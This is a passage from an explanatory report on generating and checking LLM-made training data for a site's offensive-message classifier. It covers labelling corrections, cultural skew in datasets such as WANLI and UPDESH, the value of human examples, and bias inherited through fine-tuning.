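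The researchers also tried two corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, which are related to prediction-powered inference. Both greatly reduced false differences, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

With 100 blind human labels from each group, the site's corrected difference between Indian and Nigerian messages would rightly be around zero, but the interval would extend seven to eight points either way. If Nigerian messages really were offensive 5 points more often, the site would usually miss it. To avoid both reporting a false difference and missing a real one, the site needs more human labels, and a larger model-labelled set would help very little.

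A team can also produce a false result by trying several prompts and keeping the one that gives the most interesting answer. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of the study's models and prompts showed one. The site should therefore choose its model and prompt by their accuracy on a separate human-labelled sample before it compares any groups, and publish the results from the other combinations it tried.

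## Finding and reducing cultural skew

A dataset is culturally skewed when it over-represents some cultures' places, names, norms or judgements. This skew can enter at every stage of the work. A blind audit checks only whether each label is right, so a dataset can pass one and still be unsuitable for most of its users.

### How skew enters

If a request doesn't name a country, the model defaults to one. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which text written from such requests was closest to Western cultures, and models used the word "traditional" far more often when describing non-Western cultures. Switching the language of the request changes the default but doesn't remove it. Tan and colleagues asked models 100 questions each in English and Chinese about food, festivals, manners and daily habits, and the Chinese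 questions moved the answers towards East Asia.

A model may change the setting of a seed example when it drafts a new one. One of WANLI's published seeds describes Shitamachi, an old quarter of Tokyo, and GPT-3 used its pattern to write a pair about the old port of Marseille. Another seed, about islands in the Sea of Marmara, led to directions to a French city hall. These are only two anecdotes, but they show that a draft can copy a seed's reasoning correctly while replacing its setting with a Western one.

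Translating a text doesn't change its subject. In *IndicTalk*, Gawande and Singh (2026) summarised news articles in English, then had a model turn the summaries into 1.3 million conversations that mix English with one of nine Indian languages. In a Bengali sample, two people discuss a car whose emergency braking works at up to 45 miles per hour, although drivers in India and Bangladesh use kilometres. A Bengali speaker who checked only the fluency could approve the conversation without noticing that it is about driving in another country.

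Guidelines can reflect one country's norms too. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the "OK" hand sign, which means "fine" in the United States but is rude in Turkey. If the discussion site's codebook lists the sign as friendly, a Turkish reviewer who follows the codebook will mislabel Turkish messages that use it. Reviewers from a single country may not question such a rule, and they apply their own sense of what is offensive wherever the codebook doesn't give a clear rule.

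Local people don't necessarily correct the skew if they work from a model's text. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write short English texts about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While typing, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept with one key or ignore.

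With the suggestions, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. Some of the change was in subject, such as the choice of food, but the style changed too. Indians described their own dishes and festivals more as an outsider would. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort. The groups were small, and finishing a sentence with a suggestion isn't the same as editing a complete draft. Still, the site shouldn't expect an Indian reviewer who edits an American draft to end up with the message they would have written from scratch.

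### Why correct items can form a lopsided dataset

Liu and colleagues checked WANLI for cultural skew by using software to find place names in WANLI and its source, MultiNLI, and matching each place to a country. They didn't do this with people's names, because guessing where a name comes from is unreliable and raises ethical problems. Europe and North America accounted for 79% of the mentions in WANLI and 71% in MultiNLI. The change is clearer when the figures for the United States are subtracted.

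| Share of place mentions | MultiNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 46% |
| Europe and the rest of North America | 45% | 33% |
| Everywhere else | 29% | 21% |

The shift was entirely towards the United States. Europe and the rest of North America make up 61% of the mentions of other countries in both datasets. Counting the countries mentioned would have revealed little of this shift, since WANLI mentions 210 and MultiNLI 227. The comparison can't separate GPT-3's effect from that of the choice of seeds or the filtering, each of which could have favoured American settings.

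A reviewer has no reason to discard a clear, correctly labelled pair because it mentions Wisconsin. To see how far discarding would have to go, let d be the number of American mentions to delete out of every 100 mentions in WANLI. Returning to MultiNLI's share requires:

(46 − d) / (100 − d) = 0.26

The answer is d = 27, so reviewers would have to delete 27% of all place mentions, all of them American. That is nearly three in five of the American mentions. In the actual review, they discarded 9% of the pairs for other reasons, and 46% is the American share of the mentions that remained. If they discarded another 9% of the mentions, all of them American, the share would still be about 41%.

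Replacing mentions is more efficient than deleting them. Changing 20 of every 100 mentions from American places to places elsewhere would bring the American share to 26% without shrinking the dataset. Reaching the same share by only adding mentions of other countries would take 77 new ones for every 100 existing mentions. Changing the place name alone may not be enough, because a message about a high-school prom still describes an American custom if the school is in Lagos.

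### Counting against a stated target

The site needs to decide what mix it wants before it can call a count skewed. Matching its users is a reasonable choice for training data, though the site may also want a minimum number of messages from each small group. Yuan and colleagues argue that researchers should be able to test models on both the real population and a more even one. Writing down the target mix before counting makes it harder to choose one that the dataset already meets.

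Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 messages name a place, and each of those names just one.

| Country | Share of users (target) | Messages | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 900 | 22.5% |
| Nigeria | 25% | 200 | 5% |
| United States | 15% | 2,400 | 60% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 500 | 12.5% |

If the site only deleted messages, it could keep at most 800 of the 4,000, because its 200 Nigerian messages must make up 25% of the total. It could instead replace 1,800 American messages and 100 from elsewhere with 1,100 Indian and 800 Nigerian ones. Drafting and reviewing the 1,900 new messages would cost roughly $510 at WANLI's rates, though local reviewers may charge more or less.

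For the other 6,000 messages, the site needs different clues, such as first names, currencies, sports, foods and spelling. It can ask Indian and Nigerian reviewers to sort the few hundred most common names and terms, instead of trusting a program's guess about people's origins. It should also repeat the count separately for offensive and harmless messages. If 70% of the Nigerian messages are offensive, compared with 50% of the whole dataset, a model could learn to treat Nigerian words as a sign of offence.

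A dataset can also meet its national targets with a handful of stereotypes. When Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, had GPT-4 Turbo adapt English questions for Indonesia, the model repeatedly used the komodo dragon, for example in place of beavers. A program that counts countries would record all of these questions as Indonesian, so the site should also list the most common subjects within each country.

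### What local reviewers' scores can show

Local people have to judge norms and naturalness, because counts can't show whether a message reads like something people in Lagos would write. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest recent datasets to include such a check, has 9.5 million training examples in 13 Indian languages and English. About three-quarters are reasoning problems, most of which a model translated from English. For the rest, the open model Qwen3-235B wrote questions, stories, dialogues and summaries from Wikipedia pages in each language. The team also used Wikipedia's categories for Indian culture to find 26,800 pages on subjects such as festivals, food and architecture, and based about 374,000 multi-step questions on them.

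Programs removed repetitive text and text in the wrong language. They discarded less than 2% of most parts of the dataset, but 17% of the exercises in translating from English, where the model often wrote Bengali instead of Assamese.

Native speakers then rated 2,000 of the examples written from Wikipedia, 400 in each of five languages. They scored each one from 0 to 2 on several criteria, such as fluency, following the instructions and staying in character. Of about 10,000 scores, only 27 were zero. GPT-4o scored the same examples under the same rules. Its scores agreed with the native speakers' scores 96% to 98% of the time on toxicity, but only 45% to 60% of the time on qualities such as fluency and staying in character.

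Chitale and colleagues take the scores as evidence of high quality, and the disagreement as evidence that model judges are unreliable on cultural and linguistic detail. Both conclusions may be right, but the scores aren't enough to establish either. The native speakers gave a 2 almost every time, which could happen because the data was good or because they were lenient.

The agreement figures have the same weakness. If people always give a 2, their agreement with GPT-4o is the share of examples to which GPT-4o also gives a 2. Agreement of 50% would mean that GPT-4o gave half of the examples a lower mark, and Cohen's kappa would be 0 however accurate its ratings were. GPT-4o may have marked down good sentences, or the native speakers may have overlooked awkward ones. The high agreement on toxicity isn't much more informative, since two raters who nearly always give the best mark will usually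 agree by chance.

The raters judged examples one at a time, so even a set made up entirely of city festivals could have received perfect scores. All 15 raters had university degrees, and the other eight Indian languages had no human ratings. Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia may favour well-documented urban customs over those of rural areas and minorities.

The discussion site could learn more from its reviewers by having them compare messages. It could show Nigerian reviewers 200 pairs of messages, one written by a Nigerian user and one by the model, and ask which a Nigerian is more likely to have written. If the reviewers can't tell, they'll pick the real message about half the time. If they pick it in 140 of the 200 pairs, the true rate is roughly between 64% and 76%, which is a clear sign that the drafts sound foreign.

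### Testing local knowledge

The site can test a model's local knowledge before using it for thousands of drafts. Putri and colleagues compared several ways of writing multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers. In the adaptation method, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote English questions for Indonesia, and Google's translation software put the results into Sundanese. In the direct method, GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions in each language about subjects that people had listed. The team checked 158 adapted and 300 directly written questions per language, and counted any mistake, however small.

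| Share of questions without any error | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from English | 75% | 15% |
| Written directly | 69% | 51% |

The difference in Indonesian could easily be chance, and most of the errors in the directly written questions were minor typing mistakes. The difference in Sundanese is far too large to be chance. Putri and colleagues used translation software because adapting English questions straight into Sundanese had gone even worse in a trial, with errors in 90% of the questions. When the model had to replace a bald eagle, it invented a creature called "garuda puspa", roughly "eagle flower".

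The team also recruited 12 local people, six for each language, who wrote 250 questions each. Five other people answered every question, and the team dropped those that more than three of them found ambiguous. This is a useful test of whether supposedly common knowledge really is common. GPT-4 Turbo's questions showed adequate general knowledge but less cultural depth than the local people's, even though it had their list of subjects to work from.

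Language models answered the questions written by GPT-4 Turbo more accurately than those written by people, and the gap was clearest for strong models such as GPT-4. A model-drafted test of local knowledge will therefore tend to overstate what models know. The site should have Nigerian reviewers write perhaps 100 questions about slang, jokes and insults, and use the model's answers to decide which kinds of message it can draft and which need a local writer. Newer models know more Sundanese than GPT-4 Turbo did, but only a test written by local people would show whether they know enough about the site's users.

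### Fixing attributes in advance

The simplest remedy is to specify the country instead of letting the model generate it. SynthBio's template drew nationalities from five randomly selected countries for each of eight occupations, and genders evenly from male, female and non-binary. The birthplaces in the finished dataset cover the world more evenly than those in WikiBio, although discarding some examples left the balance imperfect.

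A template controls only the attributes it lists. Yuan and colleagues found that Western institutions and awards were still over-represented after people had revised the biographies. For example, one fictional man, Seung Ki Ahn, has Korean nationality but served in the US military. Reviewers were instructed to correct anything that broke physical laws or contradicted major historical events, which did not cover a case like his. Each such life is possible, so the problem is again how often they occur.

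Templates also seem to help reviewers, judging by the pronouns in the biographies. About a third of the people should have been non-binary, but only 9% of the unedited biographies mainly used "they". After review, 23% did. The fact list gave each person's gender and reviewers were told to match it, so they could find and fix mismatches, though some inconsistencies remained. The list had no comparable entry for the country of a person's school, employer or awards. For each Nigerian message, the site could specify a city, a type of speaker and a topic that Nigerian reviewers had suggested. The model would then have less to fill in, and reviewers would have more to check against.

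### Grounding in local sources

Grounding means giving the model a document to work from, such as a local news story or encyclopedia page. UPDESH provides the most detailed evidence on whether this improves the trained model. Chitale and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on UPDESH and on three older datasets for Indian languages. UPDESH gave the best result on seven of 12 tests with Llama and eight of 12 with Phi-4. Models trained on UPDESH also did best at translation involving 16 languages that the dataset did not include.

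They then trained separate models on each half of the dataset. The understanding score is the percentage of correct answers, and the generation score measures how closely the output matches a reference text, from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Llama: understanding | Llama: generation | Phi-4: understanding | Phi-4: generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 |
| Translated reasoning problems | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
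| Text written from Wikipedia | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 |

Chitale and colleagues conclude that writing from local sources is better than plain translation. The table supports a weaker claim, because the two halves differ in their tasks as well as their sources. The generation tests consist of translation and summarisation. The Wikipedia half includes exercises in both, while the translated half consists of maths, puzzles and other reasoning problems. A fair test would use the same kinds of exercise, produced from local pages and from translated English ones. The translated problems also helped, since adding them to the Wikipedia half raised Llama's generation score from 19.7 to 32.3.

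The cultural test was less favourable to UPDESH. Seven versions of Phi-4 answered practical questions of the kind that Indian communities ask, and GPT-4o compared their answers in nearly 92,000 pairings. Chitale and colleagues used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The model trained on a version of UPDESH with shorter texts came top with 1,696, but the model trained on IndicAlign, one of the older datasets, scored 1,659, ahead of the standard UPDESH model at 1,607. That 52-point gap means that the IndicAlign model's answers should beat the standard UPDESH model's about 57% of the time.

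The ranking of the two halves is unclear. The translated half had the higher rating, 1,537 against 1,483, but the Wikipedia half won a larger share of its comparisons, 52% against 46%. The judge was also the model that had often disagreed with native speakers about fluency, so a modest difference in these ratings is weak evidence of what Indian users would prefer.

Grounding depends on which documents the model receives. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) used web documents, fictional characters and lists of topics to generate *BhashaKritika*, a set of 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. About 70% of the text that passed their filters was based on English documents, some of which they had chosen for their Indian content. They also had a good way of finding gaps. They collected over 10,000 Indian topics from Wikipedia, removed those similar to text they had already generated,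 and searched the web for documents about the rest. But this produced just 0.13 billion tokens, so it can hardly have changed the overall balance.

Zhang and colleagues applied grounding to tasks closer to the discussion site's. GPT-4o wrote web searches for five cultures and turned the results into about 1,000 labelled examples per culture. The team used each set to fine-tune a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score for detecting abusive Turkish rose from 50% to 70%, and for offensive Arabic from 39% to 69%. But without any new data, the model scored 69% on the Turkish task and 76% on the Arabic one when the prompt asked it to consider the culture. The new data helped much more with Chinese spam and gender bias. The site should therefore try a better prompt before paying for a new dataset. If it does generate examples this way, people should check them, since Zhang and colleagues relied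 on GPT-4o to keep the retrieved material accurate.

Combining cultures in one training set can also make a model perform worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on survey answers from all five cultures instead of Turkey's alone, its score on abusive Turkish fell from 63% to 48%. But with a different kind of training data, combining the cultures improved the results for Arabic.

### When to translate and when to pay local writers

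The main argument for translation is that it can supply much more text in languages that have little. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat, reports that a leading open collection of English web text has over 14 trillion words, while its multilingual counterpart has about 11 billion words of Hindi. The team translated English documents into all 22 of India's officially recognised languages, producing 2.8 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text together with natural Indian text gained more knowledge and reasoning ability than those trained on existing public collections.

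That is a strong case for translating chemistry or algebra, which change little between countries, but a weak one for translating insults. The paper warns that translated test questions can keep the assumptions of the culture they came from, and that tests of local knowledge may need local authors.

If a model can write a language well, asking it to write directly in that language is usually better than having it write in English and then translating. Manoj and colleagues had people compare the two methods across three models, and chose direct writing for all of their ten languages except Kannada, though for Tamil they used both methods. Direct writing avoids translation errors, but the earlier evidence from Chinese prompts suggests that it may only replace one default setting with another.

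Local authors are the best source of material the model hasn't learned, but their work has limits too. Putri and colleagues' 12 writers all came from Java and Bali, in a country with more than 700 languages, so their questions can't represent all of Indonesia. People can write 3,000 questions by hand, but not 9.5 million. Local writers could produce the site's 800 missing Nigerian messages for $400, if each message takes two minutes and the pay is $15 an hour. They should work without seeing the model's drafts, given how suggestions changed the Indian participants' essays.

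### Is the Western lean partly an effect of the test?

Much of the evidence that models lean towards the West comes from giving them surveys designed for people. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, argue that researchers have concluded more from these surveys than they support. They asked 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, trust, abortion and national pride. They then placed the models alongside 88 countries on a standard map of world cultures. One axis of the map runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values.

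The ten models that answered enough questions all landed in the self-expressive half of the map, where earlier research had also placed GPT models. But their exact positions varied with the prompt. Changing its tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about homosexuality for 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Two models refused to answer some questions, so they could not be placed on the map.

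Nguyen and Ahmad summarise the instability with a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) / variation between models

All three variations are standard deviations. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean reflects training data less than it reflects giving models a short survey in English. They point out that three Chinese models were also in the self-expressive half, and that a model trained for Arabic users didn't move towards Arab countries even when they filled in its missing answer.

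The instability is a good reason not to say that a model "thinks like" a particular country. It is a much weaker argument against a general Western lean, because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not with the differences between models and people. Suppose every model answers 9 or 10 to a question on which most countries average 4. If the models differ by about half a point, and each varies by half a point between runs and another half between prompts, the ratio is 2, even though every model's answer is far from 4. The ratio is also larger because the two kinds of noise are added together. The usual method for independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which would have given lower ratios and might have put some of the 49 cases below 1.

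The argument about training data is also unsettled, because Chinese models presumably learn from a lot of English text and all of the questions were in English. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that asking the questions again in Chinese and Arabic would be a better test.

Cultural skew is still hard to measure when open questions replace surveys. Tan and colleagues object that survey methods assign every answer to some culture, with no option for an answer that favours none. They added that option and had eight models judge the same set of GPT-4o's English answers. One judge rated 99% of the answers free of cultural bias, and another rated only 10% free of it. A vote among several judges, each playing a person from a different culture, gave 69%, but the rule for ties favours "no bias". Any such percentage therefore depends as much on the choice of judge as on the behaviour of the model being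 tested.

Counting the places mentioned in a finished dataset doesn't require asking a model about its values or its opinion of another model's answers. This makes Liu and colleagues' comparison of WANLI and MultiNLI fairly robust, as does their use of the same software on both. The software can still miss places, and it may miss more of them in some countries than in others. When Yuan and colleagues mapped birthplaces, they couldn't assign a continent to 23% of WikiBio's entries and 8% of SynthBio's, because the entry gave no birthplace or the software couldn't locate it. The site should have a Nigerian and an Indian reviewer mark every local reference in a random 200 messages, then compare their lists with the software's. If the software finds 95% of the American references and 60% of the Nigerian ones, the site can correct its counts before deciding how many messages to replace.

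## What a model fine-tuned on the data gains and inherits

The site is building its dataset to train a model, so the data should be judged by how well that model labels messages it wasn't trained on. Even if few labels are wrong, the model can be weak if the dataset's messages don't resemble what users write. Training on WANLI and UPDESH improved models in most tests, but neither project measured how much of the improvement came from the human checking.

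### Replacing human examples with generated ones

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) measured how performance changes as generated examples replace human ones. Its eight datasets covered fact verification, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and question answering, in which it answers a question from a passage. Given a passage and some human examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a new claim with its label or a new question with its answer. Ashok and May fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on training sets of a fixed size, varied the share of generated examples from none to all, and tested each version on the original datasets' test items.

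Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones usually reduced the fine-tuned model's performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% often reduced it more than replacing the first 90% had. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones reliably gave better results than using generated examples alone. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, and in tests in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian.

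Those 125 examples may help partly by teaching the model the form of the expected answers. GPT-3.5's answers were longer than people's and copied more of the passage. Question answering was scored with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wordy answer scores lower even if it is right. But answer form can't be the whole explanation, because fact verification has no answer to shorten, and accuracy there also fell as the generated share rose, even when the test claims came from a dataset the model had not trained on. Repetition doesn't explain the loss either, because the generated claims contained fewer duplicates than the human ones in all four fact-verification datasets.

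Ashok and May also estimated how many generated examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the scores of models trained only on generated data:

score = a₀ + a₁ ln(x)

Here x is the number of generated examples. They then added 200 human examples to a generated set, measured the new score y*, and solved for the amount of generated data that would reach it:

x* = exp((y* − a₀) / a₁)

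| Dataset | Extra generated examples needed (median) | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 |
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 |

The largest numbers come from the shape of the curve. If doubling the dataset adds one point, gaining three points takes eight times as much data, and gaining ten takes about a thousand times as much. Ashok and May advise against taking such figures literally. The negative values for FEVER occurred because its scores had stopped rising.

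The published estimate of WANLI's break-even price ratio is 73, although the sentence reporting it reverses the two prices. A human example is the better buy if it costs less than 73 times as much as a generated one. WANLI's makers paid about 27 cents for a finished pair and about a fifth of a cent for a raw draft, a ratio of nearly 150. More drafts would therefore have been the cheaper way to raise the score, provided it kept rising as drafts were added.

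A model's gains from generated training data may not keep rising as more is added. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3 70B write up to 200 examples per label for four classification tasks across 11 languages. With very few examples, the generated ones were about as useful as human-labelled ones. With more, the benefit of generated data soon levelled off compared with that of human-labelled data, which Pecher and colleagues attribute to the generated data's lower variety.

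Still, small models fine-tuned on all of the generated examples were on average about 10 percentage points more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the examples. The gain from fine-tuning was 13 points in languages with little training text, such as Welsh and Telugu, and 5 to 6 points in English and German. The comparison favours the small models, because the large model was given no examples when it classified the texts, but had ten human examples for each label and language when it generated the training data. On sentiment, the fine-tuned models were never more accurate than the large model.

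### Whether checking improves the trained model

Few studies compare a model trained on unchecked drafts with one trained on the same drafts after people have checked them. The closest is the label-replacement experiment by Chung and colleagues, which used a classifier in place of human reviewers.

Ashok and May's WANLI result is a second, unintended comparison of checked and unchecked drafts. They count WANLI as human data, but GPT-3 wrote its pairs and people labelled them, so the 200 "human" examples were checked drafts. It took about 17,000 unchecked ones to match them. Checking can't explain all of the difference, because WANLI's pairs had also gone through careful seed selection and a filter for ambiguity. The test pairs came from the same process, which gave WANLI's own examples a further advantage.

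There is more evidence about automatic checks. Developers who train models to write code often have a model write both the solutions and the tests, and keep only the solutions that pass. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) cites a comparison in which this filtering did not improve on unfiltered data. In its own experiments, harder tests raised the share of problems the trained model solved on the first attempt by about 3 points. Accepting some solutions that had failed part of a test, or having a model judge them, added 2 to 4 points, because a strict pass mark discards correct solutions along with wrong ones.

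*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) analyzes this trade-off mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Verification changes how much error the accepted examples contain, how many remain and how widely they are spread. Suppose 1,000 of the site's 10,000 drafts are bad. A strict reviewer who discards 80% of the bad drafts and 30% of the good ones leaves 6,500 drafts, of which 3.1% are bad. A lenient reviewer who discards 60% of the bad drafts and 5% of the good ones leaves 8,950, of which 4.5% are bad. The lenient reviewer's set could well produce the better model, especially if the strict reviewer mostly rejected good messages in an unfamiliar variety of English.

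Fine-tuning on unchecked data can make a model less reliable, and the wrong test can hide this. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) trained a small model on generated advice for students that nobody had verified. The model's answers became more similar to the training data but less factually reliable. A test built from the same generated advice would have shown only the improvement. As a more decisive experiment, the paper proposes comparing the model's errors on questions whose nearest training examples were verified as correct with its errors on questions whose nearest examples were verified as wrong.

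### Real texts with a model's labels

If the site has a model label real messages, the texts at least match what users write. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) tested this approach for detecting lexical bias, meaning loaded word choice, in news sentences. Three small open models labelled each sentence after seeing up to eight similar sentences that people had labelled, and the researchers used the majority label. They then balanced the results by political leaning and label, which left 48,330 sentences, about 34,000 of them for training.

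They compared a classifier trained on these labels with one trained on about 3,000 expert-labelled sentences from BABE, an existing dataset. Their main measure was Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for random ones. They also tested both classifiers on BASIL, a dataset that neither had trained on.

| Training labels | BABE: precision | BABE: recall | BABE: correlation | BASIL: correlation |
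|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3,000 sentences | 91.6% | 77.2% | 0.678 | 0.174 |
| Models, 3,000 sentences | 82.9% | 85.9% | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| Models, 34,000 sentences | 87.5% | 81.4% | 0.662 | 0.205 |

With equal amounts of training data, human labels gave a better result on BABE than model labels. Using about eleven times as many model labels closed more than half the gap. The human-trained classifier had an advantage on this test because its training sentences also came from BABE. On BASIL, the model-trained classifiers were ahead, but no classifier did well. Even after training on 34,000 sentences, the classifier flagged about five sentences that were not labelled as lexically biased for every one that was. Each result comes from a single training run, and the training sets contained different sentences, so small differences in the results may not be due to the labels.

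The larger classifier trained on model labels also scored higher than the majority vote (0.639) of the three models that labelled its training data. This is possible because scattered labelling errors are harder to learn than consistent ones, but adding more training sentences won't remove the errors that all three models share.

Horych and colleagues then made small changes to sentences and recorded how often the classifiers responded correctly.

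| Test | Trained on people's labels | Trained on models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual sentences count as unbiased | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| A different place leaves the answer unchanged | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| A pronoun in place of a name leaves it unchanged | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| A different minority group leaves it unchanged | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Loaded words turn a neutral sentence into a biased one | 41.3% | 66.4% |

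The classifier trained on models' labels was much better at noticing loaded words, although a classifier that flags more sentences will pass that test more easily. It was worse at ignoring changes that shouldn't matter. When one minority group replaced another, its answer changed in about 15% of the sentences, compared with about 10% for the classifier trained on human labels. A good overall score would not reveal this problem, but the site could test for it by replacing "Indians" with "Nigerians" in an insulting message.

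### Why subjective tasks are harder

Generated data has done worst on tasks where the label depends on the reader, as it often does for offensive messages. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had crowdworkers rank ten tasks by subjectivity. GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote 3,000 texts for each label, either from instructions alone or after seeing a few real examples. The researchers trained classifiers on equal amounts of real and generated data and tested them on real texts. The scores are F1, averaged over the labels, for some of the tasks.

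| Task, from less to more subjective | Real texts | Generated from instructions | Generated with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Spam | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Emotion in tweets | 77.7% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

Li and colleagues suggest two main reasons. The first is that the generated texts were less varied than the real ones, and the gap was wider for the subjective tasks. A model that produces only a few kinds of sarcasm, for example, leaves the rest out of the training data. The second reason is that the gold label on a subjective text is usually the majority view of a particular group of annotators, and a prompt for "a humorous text" doesn't include that view. Within most tasks, classifiers trained on generated data did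 better on texts that people agreed about. The same was true of classifiers trained on real data, but less strongly.

Subjectivity is probably only one of the causes. When crowdworkers labelled a sample of the sarcasm headlines, their agreement was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01), yet a classifier trained on real headlines scored 90%. It can't have reached that score by predicting readers' opinions. The real headlines came from selected news sources, so the classifier may have learned to recognise each source's style, which it would not have learned from GPT-3.5's headlines.

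Irony was an exception, as the texts generated from real examples trained a better classifier than the real tweets did. Li and colleagues suspect that models are good at short, creative, informal writing. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) trained emotion classifiers on generated social media comments. On a fixed set of human comments, these classifiers did about as well as those trained on human data, and often better on the rarer emotions. Generated data can therefore work for subjective tasks, but the site shouldn't assume that a good result on spam or news topics will carry over to insults.

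### Bias inheritance

A model can also learn the biases in generated data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, define bias inheritance as the spread and amplification of biases when developers fine-tune a model on potentially biased data. They controlled the amount with a bias ratio:

γ = biased generated examples / all training examples

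Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of real text and its own generated text, with ratios of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The real texts for gender were biographies of people in six professions, including nurse and software engineer. The real texts for culture were survey answers, and the tests covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures.

The prompts were deliberately written to elicit six types of bias. The bias could come from background information (contextual) or from a direct comparison between groups (contrastive). In each case, the prompt could name one attribute, combine several, or only hint at the group through details such as a person's name.

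| Test | What changed with the biased text |
|---|---|
| Naming the profession in a biography | Accuracy rose for men and fell for women |
| Recommending a salary | Salaries rose for both, but usually more for men |
| Recommending candidates to hire | Spanish candidates gained, men most of all; Arabic candidates lost |
| Detecting hate speech and similar tasks | Scores generally improved at ratios of 10% and 20% |
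| Detecting misogyny, homophobia and similar tasks | Scores fell even at low ratios, and further at higher ones |
| Writing stories about Arabic culture | Negative adjectives became more common at ratios of 20% and 50% |

The two rows on detection matter most to the discussion site. The extra data improved hate speech detection, which Li and colleagues class as only indirectly related to the biases they added, but it made the model worse at recognising prejudice against particular groups. If a site tracked only one overall score for detecting offensive messages, that score could rise while the model missed more abuse of women.

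The effects grew when Li and colleagues repeated the process, mixing real biographies with an equal amount of generated text in each round. The gap between the salaries recommended for men and women widened, and the share of Arabic candidates kept falling. Accuracy at naming professions eventually fell for men as well as women.

These results don't show what would happen with a dataset that people had checked. Li and colleagues deliberately asked for most of the biases, and nobody reviewed the generated text before training. In the single-round tests, the total amount of training data stayed the same, so a higher bias ratio meant fewer real examples. That could account for some of the losses, but it is a less likely explanation for the gender results, since men gained while women lost.

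Of these biases, explicit contrastive bias and implicit contextual bias had the worst effects. A reviewer could easily spot an explicit comparison of men and women, but might miss an implied bias because a biography containing it may look ordinary by itself.

Counting the men and women in the biographies wouldn't have revealed the problem either. When Li and colleagues had Llama generate biographies without asking for any bias, it wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architect. Yet these biographies produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations.

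The direction of the effect also depended on the model. When GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, the salaries it recommended rose for women and fell for men. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier fairness training had made it favour previously under-represented groups. A team therefore can't rely on a general belief about how language models are biased to predict which group will lose.

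They tried three remedies:

- **A warning.** Each generated text began with a sentence stating that it might contain bias. This worked best for gender bias and for simpler tasks.
- **Masking.** A placeholder replaced words such as "Arabic". This helped most when only 5% of the data was biased and the bias was explicit.
- **A change to the training objective.** Training penalised the model for representing real and generated text differently. This worked better for classification and salaries than for hiring.

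The third remedy added this term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = (average φ over real examples − average φ over generated examples)²

Here φ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a question and its answer. The penalty compares only averages, so it would be zero for a generated set with the right average but far too little variety. No remedy worked across all the tasks and bias types. Masking would also be a poor choice for the discussion site, because whether a message is offensive can depend on which group it mentions.

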